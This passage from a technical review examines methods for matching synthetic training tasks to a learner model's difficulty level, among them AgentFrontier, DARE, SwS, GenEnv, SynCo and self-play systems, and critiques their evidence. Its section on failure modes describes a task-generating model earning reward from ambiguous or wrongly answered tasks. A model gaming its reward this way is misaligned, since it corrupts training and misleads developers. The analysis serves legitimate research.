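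### Changing the pair of solvers

Chen and colleagues tried three pairs of solvers on 1,000 candidate questions to see how much the choice of solvers matters. A round is one step of reasoning that ends in a tool call or an answer.

| Weaker solver (no tools) | Stronger solver (with tools) | Questions accepted | Average rounds | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.1% | 3.32 | 2.32 |
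| Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.7% | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.0% | 2.99 | 1.99 |

Using the smaller Qwen model as the weaker solver produced more questions, but with much shorter solutions. Using DeepSeek-R1 in both roles kept the solutions long but accepted fewer questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that their default pair strikes the best balance and that the Qwen setting produces simpler data that is "less effective for advancing model capabilities".

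They didn't test that conclusion, because they didn't train a model on the questions from the other two settings. They measured how many questions each pair accepts and how long the solutions are, but a longer solution doesn't always teach more. The Qwen setting is also closest to Vygotsky's idea, since one of the learners is a newer version of the same Qwen model. This setting accepts questions too hard for the learner without tools, while the default accepts only those too hard for a much larger model.

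The two settings also seem to have been applied to different sets of questions. With DeepSeek-R1, the default, as the weaker solver, 331 questions per thousand passed, with about 770 tool calls among them. With Qwen, 477 passed, with only about 405 tool calls. Both settings used the same stronger solver. If the candidate questions had also been the same, Qwen must have answered, without tools, questions that DeepSeek-R1 had failed and that accounted for nearly half of the default set's tool calls, which is hard to believe.

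More likely, each setting refined its own questions. A weaker model fails sooner, which ends refinement earlier and leaves a simpler question. In that case, the fall from 3.32 rounds to 1.85 comes partly from less refinement, and the test can't show how the choice of filter affects a fixed set of questions.

### Training on the questions

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3 models separately on AgentFrontier trajectories and on three rival datasets: TaskCraft, which extends short questions into longer ones; MegaScience, which draws mostly on university textbooks; and MiroVerse, a broad collection for agents. They took 12,000 trajectories with correct answers from each dataset, then equalized training at 25,600 rounds per dataset. Because AgentFrontier's trajectories are longer than MiroVerse's, its training set should contain fewer questions, roughly 7,700 against 11,700 if they trimmed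 each dataset evenly.

The main test was the 2,154 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions that experts wrote across many academic subjects. R-Bench is a graduate-level multiple-choice test, xBench-ScienceQA has 100 science questions in Chinese, and the ZPD Exam comes from the AgentFrontier pipeline itself. The results below are in percent for the mid-2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could use tools in every row.

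| Training data | HLE | ZPD Exam | R-Bench | xBench-ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 47.2 | 55.1 | 40 |
| TaskCraft | 19.9 | 90.1 | 72.3 | 44 |
| MegaScience | 20.2 | 90.0 | 73.1 | 48 |
| MiroVerse | 19.6 | 86.7 | 70.6 | 49 |
| AgentFrontier, random questions | 20.9 | 89.1 | 72.2 | 44 |
| AgentFrontier, filtered questions | 25.7 | 91.4 | 74.4 | 54 |
| Filtered questions plus extra pre-training | 28.6 | 93.4 | 77.1 | 61 |

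These scores all date from 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are useful for comparing datasets but not for judging what agents can do now.

Training on the filtered AgentFrontier questions gave the 30B model an HLE score 5.5 points higher than training on the best rival dataset, a lead more than four times the standard error of the difference. The lead was 3.8 points for the 8B model and 3.9 for the 32B model. On xBench-ScienceQA, a five-point gap could easily be chance. Each of the four datasets roughly doubled the 30B model's HLE score, so about ten of the 15.5 points it gained from AgentFrontier came from something the datasets share, perhaps practice in using tools over several rounds.

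The lead over the rivals doesn't show that calibrated difficulty helped, because the datasets also differ in other ways. TaskCraft's trajectories search and browse the web and almost never run code, while MiroVerse's mostly run code. AgentFrontier's combine academic search, browsing and code. In a sample of 200 of its questions, the main challenge was quantitative reasoning in 39%, combining knowledge from several sources in 27%, critical thinking in 17.5% and abstraction in 16.5%. Such a mixture might suit HLE regardless of how hard the questions are.

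The comparison with random questions in the paper's appendix is more informative. It uses 12,000 trajectories drawn at random from the same pool of refined questions, so the documents, question writer and refinement are the same. Training on the filtered questions gave better results in all twelve comparisons (three models on four tests). On HLE, the 30B model trained on random questions scored only 0.7 points above the best rival, and filtering added another 4.8. Most of AgentFrontier's lead for that model therefore came from selection.

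However, selection removes both the questions that the weaker solver can answer and those that the stronger solver fails three times. Chen and colleagues do not state whether the random set included trajectories with wrong answers. The stronger solver gets only 29.5% of candidates right on one attempt, so if they did not screen the random set, about 70% of its trajectories would contain wrong answers. The experiment would then mainly show that correct examples are better than incorrect ones. To isolate the effect of difficulty, they would need to compare the filtered set with correct trajectories drawn at random, including those for questions that the weaker solver also answered.

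The filter raised HLE scores by 1.9 points for the 8B model, 2.9 for the 32B and 4.8 for the 30B. Before training and without tools, the three had scored 4.0, 7.3 and 9.2, so the stronger models gained more. The filter was built around DeepSeek-R1, which is stronger than all three, and this pattern would be expected if the questions suited learners close to its level. However, three models are too few to establish a trend.

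The last row of the table adds further pre-training on 50 billion tokens, made up of a million condensed passages and 20 million recall questions. This raised the HLE score by 2.9 points to 28.6%, above the 26.6% that OpenAI reported for its research agent and slightly below the 29.8% that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3.1, the model whose trajectories the learner had imitated. Chen and colleagues ran the pre-training only on the 30B model and did not compare it with the same amount of ordinary text. The additional facts alone may explain the gain.

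### The ZPD Exam

Chen and colleagues used the same pipeline to build a test, the ZPD Exam, from 30,000 scientific papers published from 2023 to 2025 and kept out of the training data. The rule for including a question is stricter than for training data: DeepSeek-R1 must fail it three times without tools and then solve it three times out of three with them. Because the same model replaces both solvers, this is closer to Vygotsky's comparison of one child with and without help. The first version has a private set and 1,024 public questions, 37% of them in mathematics and 24% in computer science and AI.

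Models scored much higher on the exam with tools than without them. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 11.3%, and none of the others did better. With tools, GPT-5 scored 75.0%, o3 77.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 86.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1 93.1%. So in 2025 these models could rarely answer the questions from memory. Models that have since trained on the same papers may do better without tools.

Chen and colleagues divide the scores into three zones, attributing scores below 20 to the model's own knowledge, scores from 20 to 60 to agents that can use tools but plan poorly, and scores above 60 to mastery. The questions only weakly support such a detailed interpretation. One question is which three groups of seabed organisms cover more ground at greater depth in an uninhabited part of the Marshall Islands. The answer looks like a single finding from one paper, so an agent that finds the paper has little left to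 do.

The ranking, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 beat GPT-5 by 18 points, may also favour DeepSeek's models. A question enters the exam only if DeepSeek-R1 reaches the stored answer every time. This keeps out many broken questions, but it also selects questions that a DeepSeek model interprets the same way as the pipeline, which uses DeepSeek-R1 to write questions.

The exam also quickly came close to saturation. Fine-tuning on any of the four datasets raised the 30B model's score from 47.2% to between 87% and 91%, and the 8B and 32B models scored slightly higher after training on TaskCraft than on AgentFrontier. Chen and colleagues plan to generate new versions as models improve, which would keep the exam hard for whichever model they use to select the questions.

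### Whose zone is it?

DeepSeek-R1 served as a proxy for the learners, which were much smaller. This works well for finding questions that the learners can't answer without tools. The ZPD Exam consists of questions that DeepSeek-R1 can't answer without tools, and the untrained Qwen models, also without tools, answered only 5% to 6% of them. A weaker model can rarely answer from memory what a stronger model of similar age can't. The drawback is that questions DeepSeek-R1 can answer but the learner can't are treated as too simple and sent to pre-training.

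The absence of tools is a bigger problem. An agent normally works with search and code, so what it can do alone includes what it can do with them. The exam's questions were beyond an unaided model, but the 30B model answered 47.2% of them with tools before any training.

No model can succeed on the duplicate-order task without the shop's tools, so the rule would send even the version with the order number to fine-tuning.

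Using the learner itself, with its own tools, as the weaker solver would fix this. The version with the order number would drop out, and the office furniture task would qualify if a stronger model could solve it. But the learner solves the missing-number version half the time, so if it made only one attempt, that version would qualify or not by chance. Group-relative training needs that version, so a rule that selects tasks the learner can't do but another model can suits fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning.

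Chen and colleagues are more hopeful about reinforcement learning, though they did not run it. After fine-tuning, the 30B model solved 21.7% of 300 held-out AgentFrontier questions on the first attempt and 40.7% within eight attempts. They take the increase as evidence that the questions are neither trivial nor impossible and that reinforcement learning would find successes to build on. But if every question had a solve rate of 21.7%, the model would have solved 86% of them at least once in eight attempts, so the real solve rates must be very uneven. For at least 59% of the questions, a group of eight attempts would contain no success and give the model nothing to learn from.

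The help the learner receives is also cruder than the help Vygotsky described. The stronger solver provides a complete solution, and in the first version of their paper Chen and colleagues acknowledged that this scaffolding (temporary support for a learner) is "all-or-nothing". They proposed developing graded help, from general hints to specific sub-goals, so that an agent could also learn when to ask for it. The adjustable hints in *Staying in the Sweet Spot* come closer to graded help.

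A pipeline that uses one fixed pair of solvers also can't adjust as the learner's zone of proximal development shifts. Chen and colleagues describe a curriculum that adapts as the model improves, but they trained each model once on a fixed set. GenEnv, a task generator, applies the same idea during training by adjusting its tasks as the learner changes.

### Bloom's taxonomy as a plan for training data

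Bloom's taxonomy, the six-level scale that Shahgir and colleagues used to show how much synthetic data tests recall, also comes from education. Developers have used it to plan which questions to generate and in what order to train on them, but it sets only the intended difficulty.

The best evidence on the order of training data comes from Lee, Cho and Yoo's *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023). They collected 5,600 concepts from school and university courses in 45 subjects and had ChatGPT write questions about each one with 19 templates. The templates covered only the three lowest levels of Bloom's taxonomy (remember, understand and apply), because questions at the higher levels often have no clear answer. Removing questions that did not match relevant Wikipedia passages reduced the set from 107,000 to 66,000.

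They then fine-tuned LLaMA 2 13B on the same data in different orders. One order, interleaving, cycles through all the subjects at the lowest level before moving up a level. Another order, blocking, works through one subject at a time from the lowest level to the highest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three multiple-choice tests of general and scientific knowledge.

| Order of training data | MMLU | ARC, hard set | OpenBookQA |
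|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 55.0 | 56.3 | 48.0 |
| Random | 54.8 | 57.4 | 49.4 |
| Blocking | 55.6 | 56.6 | 48.6 |
| Interleaving | 57.7 | 58.7 | 51.8 |

Interleaving beat random order by about three points on MMLU without extra compute. MMLU has some 14,000 questions, so the gap is too large to come from the choice of test questions, though another training run might change it. Lee and colleagues think blocking did worse because a large training batch then contains only one subject, so each update pulls the model towards that subject. Two other orders that moved up the levels within each concept or subject also gave smaller gains than interleaving. The benefit seems to require raising the level across the whole dataset while mixing the subjects at every point.

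It isn't clear that the benefit comes from difficulty. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that what is hard for a student may not be hard for a language model, and they did not measure LLaMA's accuracy on questions at each level. They also expect the effect of order to shrink for larger models and longer training. None of their data involved agents.

Bloom's levels can also determine the mix of questions to write. *Cognitively Layered Data Synthesis for Domain Adaptation of LLMs* (Linghu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to tracking satellites and space debris. It defines nine question types, from telling concepts apart to designing procedures and choosing between engineering solutions, and assigns each to one or two of Bloom's six levels. About 60% of the data came from the five most demanding types. A model wrote the questions from technical documents and answered each one 16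 times, and another model filtered the answers, leaving about 230,000 examples.

They trained Qwen3-8B on these examples together with 600,000 general ones. On 1,644 questions from the same pipeline, a judge model rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's 82% of the time when both answered directly, and 74% when both reasoned first. With reasoning, the trained model did worse on some general tests, falling from 85.3% to 75.9% on following instructions and from 46.7% to 40.1% on writing code.

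The comparison with an untrained model shows that training on documents about a specialized field makes a model better at answering questions about that field. Linghu and colleagues did not train a model on questions written from the same documents without the nine types, so the levels may have contributed nothing. They say the questions get steadily harder from "remember" to "create", but they don't report scores by level, so readers can't check whether Qwen3-8B did worse on the higher levels.

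## Generators that follow the learner during training

A fixed set of tasks becomes poorly calibrated as the learner improves. After a few hundred updates, the learner may have mastered the missing-number version of the duplicate-order task and begun to solve the office furniture task, which a developer choosing tasks before training would have rejected as too hard. Remeasuring every solve rate every few updates would fix this, but it would take far more attempts than the training itself.

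### Estimates of difficulty drift

Developers therefore estimate difficulty from evidence that takes less compute to collect. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate five kinds of estimate stay while a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trains with GRPO. The five kinds were estimates from similarity to problems with known solve rates, estimates from the randomness of the model's output, the model's own judgement, a running statistical estimate, and the failure rate the last time the problem came up. The paper compared each with fresh attempts by the current model.

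All five were off by more than 0.25 on average, or about two attempts in eight. Much of that error is chance, since two separate sets of attempts by the same model also differed by about 0.17. But the errors of all five began to grow after roughly 40 training steps. When the researchers picked problems with an estimated solve rate of one half, many had actual solve rates far from that.

DARE's own estimate reuses old attempts. It stores each attempt with its result and the probability that the model gave it at the time. Later it computes how likely the current model is to write the same text, and weights the attempt by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The estimated failure rate is

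d̂ = Σ wₖ(1 − rₖ) / Σ wₖ,

where rₖ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and wₖ is the weight. Suppose the buffer holds four successes and four failures on the missing-number version. If training has made the successful attempts 1.8 times as likely and the failed ones 0.2 times as likely, the estimated failure rate falls from 0.5 to 0.8/8, or 0.1, without a single new attempt.

This may work less well for agents. The weight is a product of probability ratios over every token, so if each token is 0.1% more likely under the current model, a trajectory of 2,000 tokens gets a weight of 7.4. One or two long trajectories can then dominate the estimate. DARE limits the weights, which keeps the estimate stable but makes it less faithful to the current model.

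The main effect of choosing problems by estimated difficulty was faster training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored 67.4% after training on randomly chosen problems and between 67.9% and 69.8% with the six ways of estimating difficulty. The standard error of each score is about two points. The model's own estimates, which were too high for easy problems, tied with DARE's for the best result.

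Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection alone is not enough. Their full method gives easy problems fewer attempts and hard problems more, and it rewards short correct answers to easy problems. It also keeps some easy and hard problems in training by drawing each problem with a probability proportional to (d̂(1 − d̂))^(κ/2), which at κ = 2 is the variance of the reward. The formula gives no weight to a problem whose stored attempts all failed, because d̂ is then exactly 1. Unless the software sets d̂ slightly below 1 in such cases, the learner never sees the problem again, even if it could now solve it.

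### Adapting the tasks once

Selection can only use tasks that already exist. *Synthetic Data RL* (Guo, Guo et al., 2025) rewrites tasks to fit the learner before training begins. GPT-4o writes 500 questions from a description of the task and some retrieved text, and Qwen2.5-7B answers each one once. GPT-4o then writes harder versions of the questions Qwen answered correctly and easier versions of the ones it got wrong. In the shop example, GPT-4o would remove the order number from the version the learner solves to make it harder, and cut the forty pending orders in the furniture task to, say, six to make it easier.

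Qwen then attempts each question several times, and the 500 questions with the lowest pass rates above zero become the training set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after group-relative training, averaged over three runs. GSM8K and MATH test maths, LogiQA tests logical reading, and MedQA uses medical exam questions.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | LogiQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
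| No training | 62.5 | 63.0 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Full method | 91.7 | 71.7 | 53.4 | 61.9 |
| No rewriting | 89.1 | 70.0 | 50.2 | 60.9 |
| Highest pass rates selected | 90.5 | 71.0 | 51.2 | 61.0 |
| Lowest pass rates selected | 90.7 | 70.5 | 52.8 | 60.5 |

Most of the gain comes without adaptation. Rewriting adds one to three points, and part of that may come from having more questions to choose from, since 500 questions without rewrites leave nothing to select. The method also adapts only to the untrained model.

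*SwS*, the maths pipeline by Liang and colleagues, adapts only after a first stage of reinforcement learning has shown where the learner is stuck. It records the learner's accuracy on each training problem in every pass through the data. A problem counts as a weakness if accuracy never reaches 50% and falls over time. Read literally, this rule leaves out problems the learner never solves, because accuracy on them stays at zero. For a 32-billion-parameter learner, 1,905 of 17,545 problems counted as weaknesses.

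Llama-3.3-70B then extracts the concepts behind these problems, such as "distance and midpoint formulas in 3D space", and writes new problems that recombine concepts from the same branch of maths. Branches in which the learner failed more often get more new problems. Llama-3.3-70B and a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, rate the quality of each problem, and this filter removed 78% of them in the 32-billion-parameter experiment. A strong reasoning model then supplies the answers. Finally, the learner attempts each problem eight times, and the pipeline keeps those it solves in 25% to 75% of attempts, which was nearly 35% of the problems. This rule has a 93% chance of keeping a problem whose true solve rate is 50%, a 50% chance if the rate is 20%, and a 19% chance if it is 90%.

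Liang and colleagues added 40,000 such problems to the original data and trained for another 600 steps. The 7-billion-parameter learner then averaged 56.7% over eight maths tests, compared with 46.7% after the same number of steps on the original data alone. The 32-billion-parameter learner averaged 68.4%, compared with 60.7%. These averages depend heavily on the 2024 and 2025 sets from AIME, an American mathematics competition, which have 30 questions each. The larger learner's score on the 2025 set rose by 33.3 points in a single run, but by only 7.2 on average over 32 runs. Using the 32-run figures for both AIME sets cuts the larger learner's average gain over the eight tests from 7.7 points to 4.3, and the smaller learner's from 10.0 to 8.3.

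The comparison also sets new problems against old ones, so it doesn't isolate difficulty. Liang and colleagues did so better in a separate test, where they added 40,000 problems that the 7-billion-parameter learner had solved five to seven times out of eight, three to five times, or one to four times. The easy problems helped most at first and then stopped helping, while the harder ones brought slower but longer-lasting gains. A set that is right for the first 50 steps may therefore be wrong for the next 150, which is a reason to adapt the set more than once.

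### Rewarding a generator for the learner's success rate

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train the generator along with the learner. The learner is an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a second copy of that model, the simulator, writes the tasks. In each pass through the data, the simulator writes variations of existing tasks, the agent attempts them, and the simulator receives a reward based on the share p̂ of attempts that succeed:

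R = exp(−β(p̂ − α)²).

Here α is the target success rate, set to 0.5, and β controls how fast the reward falls as the success rate moves away from α. If β were 10, the simulator would get a reward of 1 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.54 at 25% or 75%, and 0.08 when the agent always or never succeeds. Guo and colleagues fine-tune the simulator on its own tasks, weighting each in proportion to exp(R). They chose 0.5 because, they argue, reward variance peaks there, and they describe the target as a zone of proximal development.

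The simulator also does not train on batches in which p̂ is more than 0.1 from the target, and this rule may matter more than the formula. With β = 10, the reward for the remaining batches ranges only from 0.90 to 1, so their weights differ by at most 10%. In at least one version of the method, the simulator writes four variations of each task. If p̂ is the share of those four that are solved, only batches with exactly two solved are kept, and they all get the same reward.

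Guo and colleagues prove that with enough attempts the reward ranks types of task correctly by their distance from the target. Their bound is conservative, though. It requires about 220 attempts at each of two types to guarantee less than a 5% chance of ranking them wrongly when the agent solves one half the time and the other 20% of the time.

The larger problem is that p̂ describes a batch rather than a single task. If the agent always solves two of the four variations and never solves the other two, the batch earns the full reward even though none of the four is a mixed-outcome task.

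During training, the agent's success rate on simulated tasks rose from 13.8% and settled between about 40% and 60%. The simulator may have caused this by adjusting its tasks, but an agent improving on tasks of constant difficulty would also start low and climb. Guo and colleagues report that the agent's responses grew from 137 to 204 tokens by the sixth pass, which they take as a sign of harder tasks.

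Training raised the agent's score from 14.2% to 54.5% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and from 7.0% to 41.8% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. Guo and colleagues split ALFWorld's tasks into single steps and scored each turn of the BFCL conversations separately, so the scores measure how well the agent chooses its next action more than how well it completes long tasks.

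### Where "3.3 times less data" comes from

The data-efficiency claim is based on one comparison on BFCL. Guo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, write 1,777 variations of the 544 training tasks in advance, or 3.27 per original task. An agent trained with these variations scored 0.438 on the validation set. The agent trained with GenEnv scored 0.458, and the paper counts only the 544 original tasks as its data.

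That count leaves out the tasks the simulator wrote during training. A version of GenEnv whose simulator never trains writes four variations of each task in each of ten passes. If the full method writes as many, it generates 21,760 tasks, about twelve times as many as Gemini wrote. GenEnv's tasks come from a 7-billion-parameter model and may well cost less, but the paper doesn't compare the costs. It does show that training on many tasks from a small, adapting simulator can work slightly better than training on fewer tasks from a large, fixed one.

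The comparison with the untrained simulator is better evidence about calibration. That version also writes new tasks in every pass but receives no reward for hitting the target. GenEnv scored 12.3% higher, so steering the tasks toward the target helped. If the percentage is relative, the untrained version scored about 0.41, below the agent trained on Gemini's data, so new tasks alone were not enough to beat that data.

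### What SynCo's reward achieved

*SynCo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the generator separately for each task and records each task's outcome. The experiments use only mathematics problems, without tools. The generator and the learner both start as copies of Qwen3-8B. In each of 100 steps, the generator reads a summary of recent tasks, the learner's results and the reasons for past rejections, then writes 32 problems with solutions and answers. The learner makes four attempts at each problem that passes the checks. Both models are then updated by group-relative training.

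The generator's reward for a problem is a product,

r = G(quality) × G(reliability) × T(μ),

where μ is the share of the four attempts that succeed. T is 2μ up to one half and 2(1 − μ) above it, so it equals 1 for two successes, 0.5 for one or three, and 0 when all four attempts agree. Quality covers matters such as completeness and overlap with recent problems. Reliability measures whether the generator's solution agrees with its own final answer. G turns each score into a gate that is shut at 0.5 or below and fully open at 1. A rejected problem costs the generator 0.5.

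SynCo's learner averaged 78.72% over eight maths tests, compared with 75.85% when the generator was frozen, meaning it still read the learner's results but was not trained. The untrained model scored 72.36%. More than half of the 2.87-point gain over the frozen generator came from the two AIME sets, where SynCo solved two more of the 30 questions in each. The average gain on the other six tests was 1.6 points. A version with 4-billion-parameter models gained 1.5 points over its frozen counterpart. Of the 56 extra problems that the larger model solved on the four tests Yang and colleagues analysed, it had failed 45 before training.

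The gain is hard to trace to better-calibrated tasks. Of the 2,940 problems that passed the checks, only 475 (16.2%) had mixed outcomes. The learner solved half of the problems in all four attempts and a third of them in none. Its average solve rate was 59%, close to the ideal. If every problem had had that solve rate, 85% would have had mixed outcomes. This is a real example of the weakness of rewarding a batch average, as GenEnv does.

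Training the generator barely raised the share of problems in a batch that had mixed outcomes. Over the 58 steps for which Yang and colleagues have records of both versions, the share was 14.5% with a trained generator and 13.7% with a frozen one, a difference of about 15 problems in total. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain the higher scores by itself. The trained generator may have improved its problems in some other way, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

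The share of problems with mixed outcomes also fell during training, from 31.3% in the earliest tenth of the problems to 9.5% in the last tenth. The share that the learner solved every time rose from 34.4% to 59.9%. The learner improved faster than the generator raised the difficulty, even though the generator's reward depended on keeping up. The problems became less useful, although they became more varied by SynCo's own measure.

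The generator also labelled the difficulty of each problem as it wrote it, and the labels did not identify the useful ones.

| Generator's label | Problems | All four attempts failed | Mixed outcomes | All four succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 630 | 30.2% | 16.8% | 53.0% |
| Middle band | 1,926 | 32.8% | 16.0% | 51.1% |
| Hard or too hard | 363 | 44.1% | 16.0% | 39.9% |

The learner failed more often on problems the generator labeled harder, so the labels were somewhat informative. But as the labels got harder, problems shifted from "always solved" to "never solved", and the share in between stayed the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that only the learner's attempts can show whether a problem is useful. Testing problems this way means that about five in six groups of attempts go to problems that teach the learner nothing.

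SynCo's problems still suited the original Qwen3-8B better than those in three large fixed collections. When that model attempted samples from each, 22.8% of SynCo's problems had mixed outcomes, compared with 10.9% for the best of the fixed collections.

### Self-play with tools

Self-play loosely refers to systems in which models write the tasks that they or their partners train on, with few or no human examples. In R-Zero (2025), a Challenger writes problems near the limit of a Solver's ability, and the two train in alternating stages. R-Zero reached 73.58% in SynCo's comparison. Agent0 (2025), Dr. Zero (2026) and CoEvolve (2026) extend the idea to learners that use tools, and differ mainly in what guides the generator.

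| System | Learner | What steers the generator |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Solver without tools | Tasks near the edge of the Solver's ability |
| *Agent0* | Agent that calls tools while reasoning | A reward for tasks that need tools, a penalty for repetition and an adjustment for ambiguity |
| *Dr. Zero* | Search agent that works over several turns | A reward based on difficulty, with questions grouped by their number of hops |
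| *CoEvolve* | Tool-using agent | Signs of forgetting and uncertainty in the agent's trajectories |

Agent0 rewards tool use because a learner could solve half the tasks by mental arithmetic, and its success rate wouldn't show that it never needed its code interpreter. To show that tasks grew harder, the paper kept an early version of the agent fixed and tested it on tasks from three successive rounds. The fixed agent's pass rate fell with each round. This is consistent with the tasks getting harder, but the rate would also fall if later rounds contained more tasks with wrong reference answers.

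Dr. Zero aims to reduce the compute needed to train the generator. Group-relative training compares several questions written for the same prompt, and the search agent must attempt each one several times, so comparing eight questions with eight attempts each would take 64 search sessions. Dr. Zero instead compares questions with the same number of hops, which avoids generating a new group for every prompt. In one test its agent gave exactly the right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 23.8% for Search-o1, which adds search to a model without training it. Dr. Zero also did better than R-Zero when R-Zero had the same search tools, which is a closer comparison.

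CoEvolve draws its signals from the agent's behavior as well as its success rate. If the shop agent stops asking for confirmation before cancelling, a generator that reacts to forgetting can write more tasks in which asking matters. A generator that targets only a 50% success rate might never return to that skill.

*Agentic Qwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) updates the tasks between rounds of training instead of training a generator. The early tasks have one correct path, such as finding a flight, booking it and confirming. After each round, Qwen3-235B uses the learner's attempts to add branches for other situations, such as a sold-out flight, and turns each branch into its own task. It also writes users who push the agent towards the wrong branch. In the shop, one branch would have an order that is already delivered and a customer who insists that the agent can still cancel it.

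An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.4 over seven tests of tool use, up from 23.8. Qwen3-235B, which wrote the tasks, scored 52.0. Lyu and colleagues stopped after three rounds because the smaller model's scores were nearing Qwen3-235B's, which suggests that further rounds would improve scores little.

### How the loop goes wrong

A generator can get a high reward for flawed tasks. If a request doesn't specify which of two identical chair orders to cancel, a learner that guesses succeeds half the time. With four attempts, SynCo's T would average 0.63 on such a task, compared with 0.37 on a sound task that the learner solves 20% of the time. Unless another check catches the ambiguity, training pushes the generator towards requests that no one could answer reliably. Wrong stored answers can also raise GenEnv's batch reward. If two of four variations have the wrong refund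 card in the stored database and the learner solves the other two every time, its success rate on the batch is exactly 50%.

The checks inside these loops are often weak at catching wrong stored answers. GenEnv adds an attempt to the agent's training pool if its tool calls run and the verifier works without errors, but the stored answer could still be wrong. SynCo solves each problem again independently and rejects it if the answers disagree. It calls no outside model, so this check is probably only about as good as the 8-billion-parameter models being trained. It accepted 92% of the problems. Some of the third that the learner never solved may have been broken, and there is no way to tell from the attempts how many.

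SwS reports how much a lower limit on the solve rate improves answer accuracy. Liang and colleagues had a weaker model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, answer 500 test problems with known solutions. Its single attempts were right on 80.6% of them, and its most common answers on 85.4%. Keeping only problems on which at least half of its answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.4%. Requiring the learner to reach the same answer at least 25% of the time raised it to 97.5% on the 407 remaining problems. A learner rarely makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer, so the limit removes most wrong answers. The limit is less effective when a guess can match a wrong answer, as in multiple-choice questions, and it fails if the two models tend to make the same mistake.

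The variety of tasks can also shrink. A generator that finds a reliable source of mixed outcomes, such as two chairs in different fabrics, can earn its reward by writing that task again with new names, and the learner then gets better at that kind of task. Even a fixed generator tends to repeat itself. When Guo, Guo and colleagues showed GPT-4o one question about the degree of a polynomial, it wrote more questions about the same thing. They fixed this by having it first describe the general pattern of the task. With 100 human examples, the score on MATH was 65.0% without this description and 72.0% with it. A penalty for repetition, as in Agent0, addresses the same problem, though SynCo's results show that new-looking problems are not necessarily useful.

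Errors can also feed back into later rounds. Suppose the generator often stores the wrong refund card in its answers, so the learner fails refund tasks. Refunds would then look like a weakness, and a generator that targets weaknesses would write more refund tasks with the same mistake. If the learner matches some of the wrong answers, training reinforces them. A later check that compares the learner's answer with the stored one would then pass more broken tasks.

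Liang and colleagues saw a milder version when a 14-billion-parameter model did every job in SwS. It rated more of its own problems "perfect" and fewer "bad" than the outside models had in the 32-billion-parameter experiment. The problems were also easier, and the trained learner solved nearly half of them in every attempt. The average gain was 1.2 points, but the 32-run scores on the two AIME sets fell by 1.8 and 4.5 points.

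Something outside the training loop has to determine which answers are correct. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one model to write and solve tasks about code, and running the program gives the answer. The title of *J-Zero* (2026) names a judge alongside the challenger and the solver, which helps only if the judge doesn't share their mistakes. Lyu and colleagues keep a task only if a strong model solves it in the simulated environment and follows the intended branch. In the shop example, the generator could choose only the settings, such as how many similar orders the customer has and which details differ, and the real cancellation tool could produce the stored answer. Rewarding mixed outcomes could then no longer lead to wrong refunds, although the wording of the request could still be ambiguous.

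## Does matching difficulty to the learner save data?

Running solvers on every task, training a generator and checking stored answers all use computation that could instead train the learner on more tasks. Whether calibration saves anything depends on which of these steps a study counts and what it compares the calibrated tasks with.

### Four ways to count a saving

Data efficiency is how much a learner improves per training task, or per unit of computing spent on making and using the tasks. Studies measure savings in training tasks, attempts, tokens, GPU hours, or total resources used. That total includes generating tasks that are later discarded and running solvers to decide which tasks to keep.

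Suppose a learner reaches the same score after training on 1,000 calibrated variants of the duplicate-order task as after training on 2,000 random ones. To find the 1,000, the developer had the learner attempt 3,000 variants eight times each. Training also takes eight attempts per task in every pass through the data. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Calibrated | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in training | 1,000 | 2,000 |
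| Tasks generated | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Total attempts, one training pass | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| Total attempts, five training passes | 64,000 | 80,000 |

Calibration halves the number of training tasks, but it saves attempts only if training makes more than three passes over them. By then some of the measured solve rates will be out of date.

Real calibration can require more than this. Kulikov and colleagues started with more than 10,000 computer-science papers and got 2,800 accepted questions, and a final quality check kept 1,300. At 6.6 rounds per accepted question and usually three weak-solver attempts per round, each question kept took about 43 weak-solver attempts. That count excludes the work of the strong solver and the judge, and the papers that never yielded a question. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) reports that even having a language model rate each question's difficulty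 is very expensive and often gives poor results. Its method instead picks training examples based on the opening tokens of their reasoning.

Calibration costs may hardly matter in a long training run. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of around $2,400 in computing per task for reinforcement learning. If that is right, eight calibration attempts at a dollar each add a negligible $8.

### The ideal test

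The cleanest test would use one generator, one learner and one budget, and vary only difficulty. The generator writes a large pool of tasks, and a check on the stored answers removes broken tasks, which would otherwise end up in the hardest group. The learner attempts each task many times, and the developer sorts the tasks into groups by solve rate. Every group needs the same mix of tasks, so in the shop each would contain equal shares of refunds, cancellations and address changes.

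A separate copy of the learner then trains on each group, with the same number of tasks and attempts. Another copy trains on a random sample of the whole pool, which is what a developer would use without calibration. Each run needs repeating, and the final test should use tasks that the generator did not produce.

To show that calibration saves data, a study also has to compare scores at several training set sizes. A comparison at one size shows which set is better, but not how many random tasks it would take to match the score from 1,000 calibrated ones.

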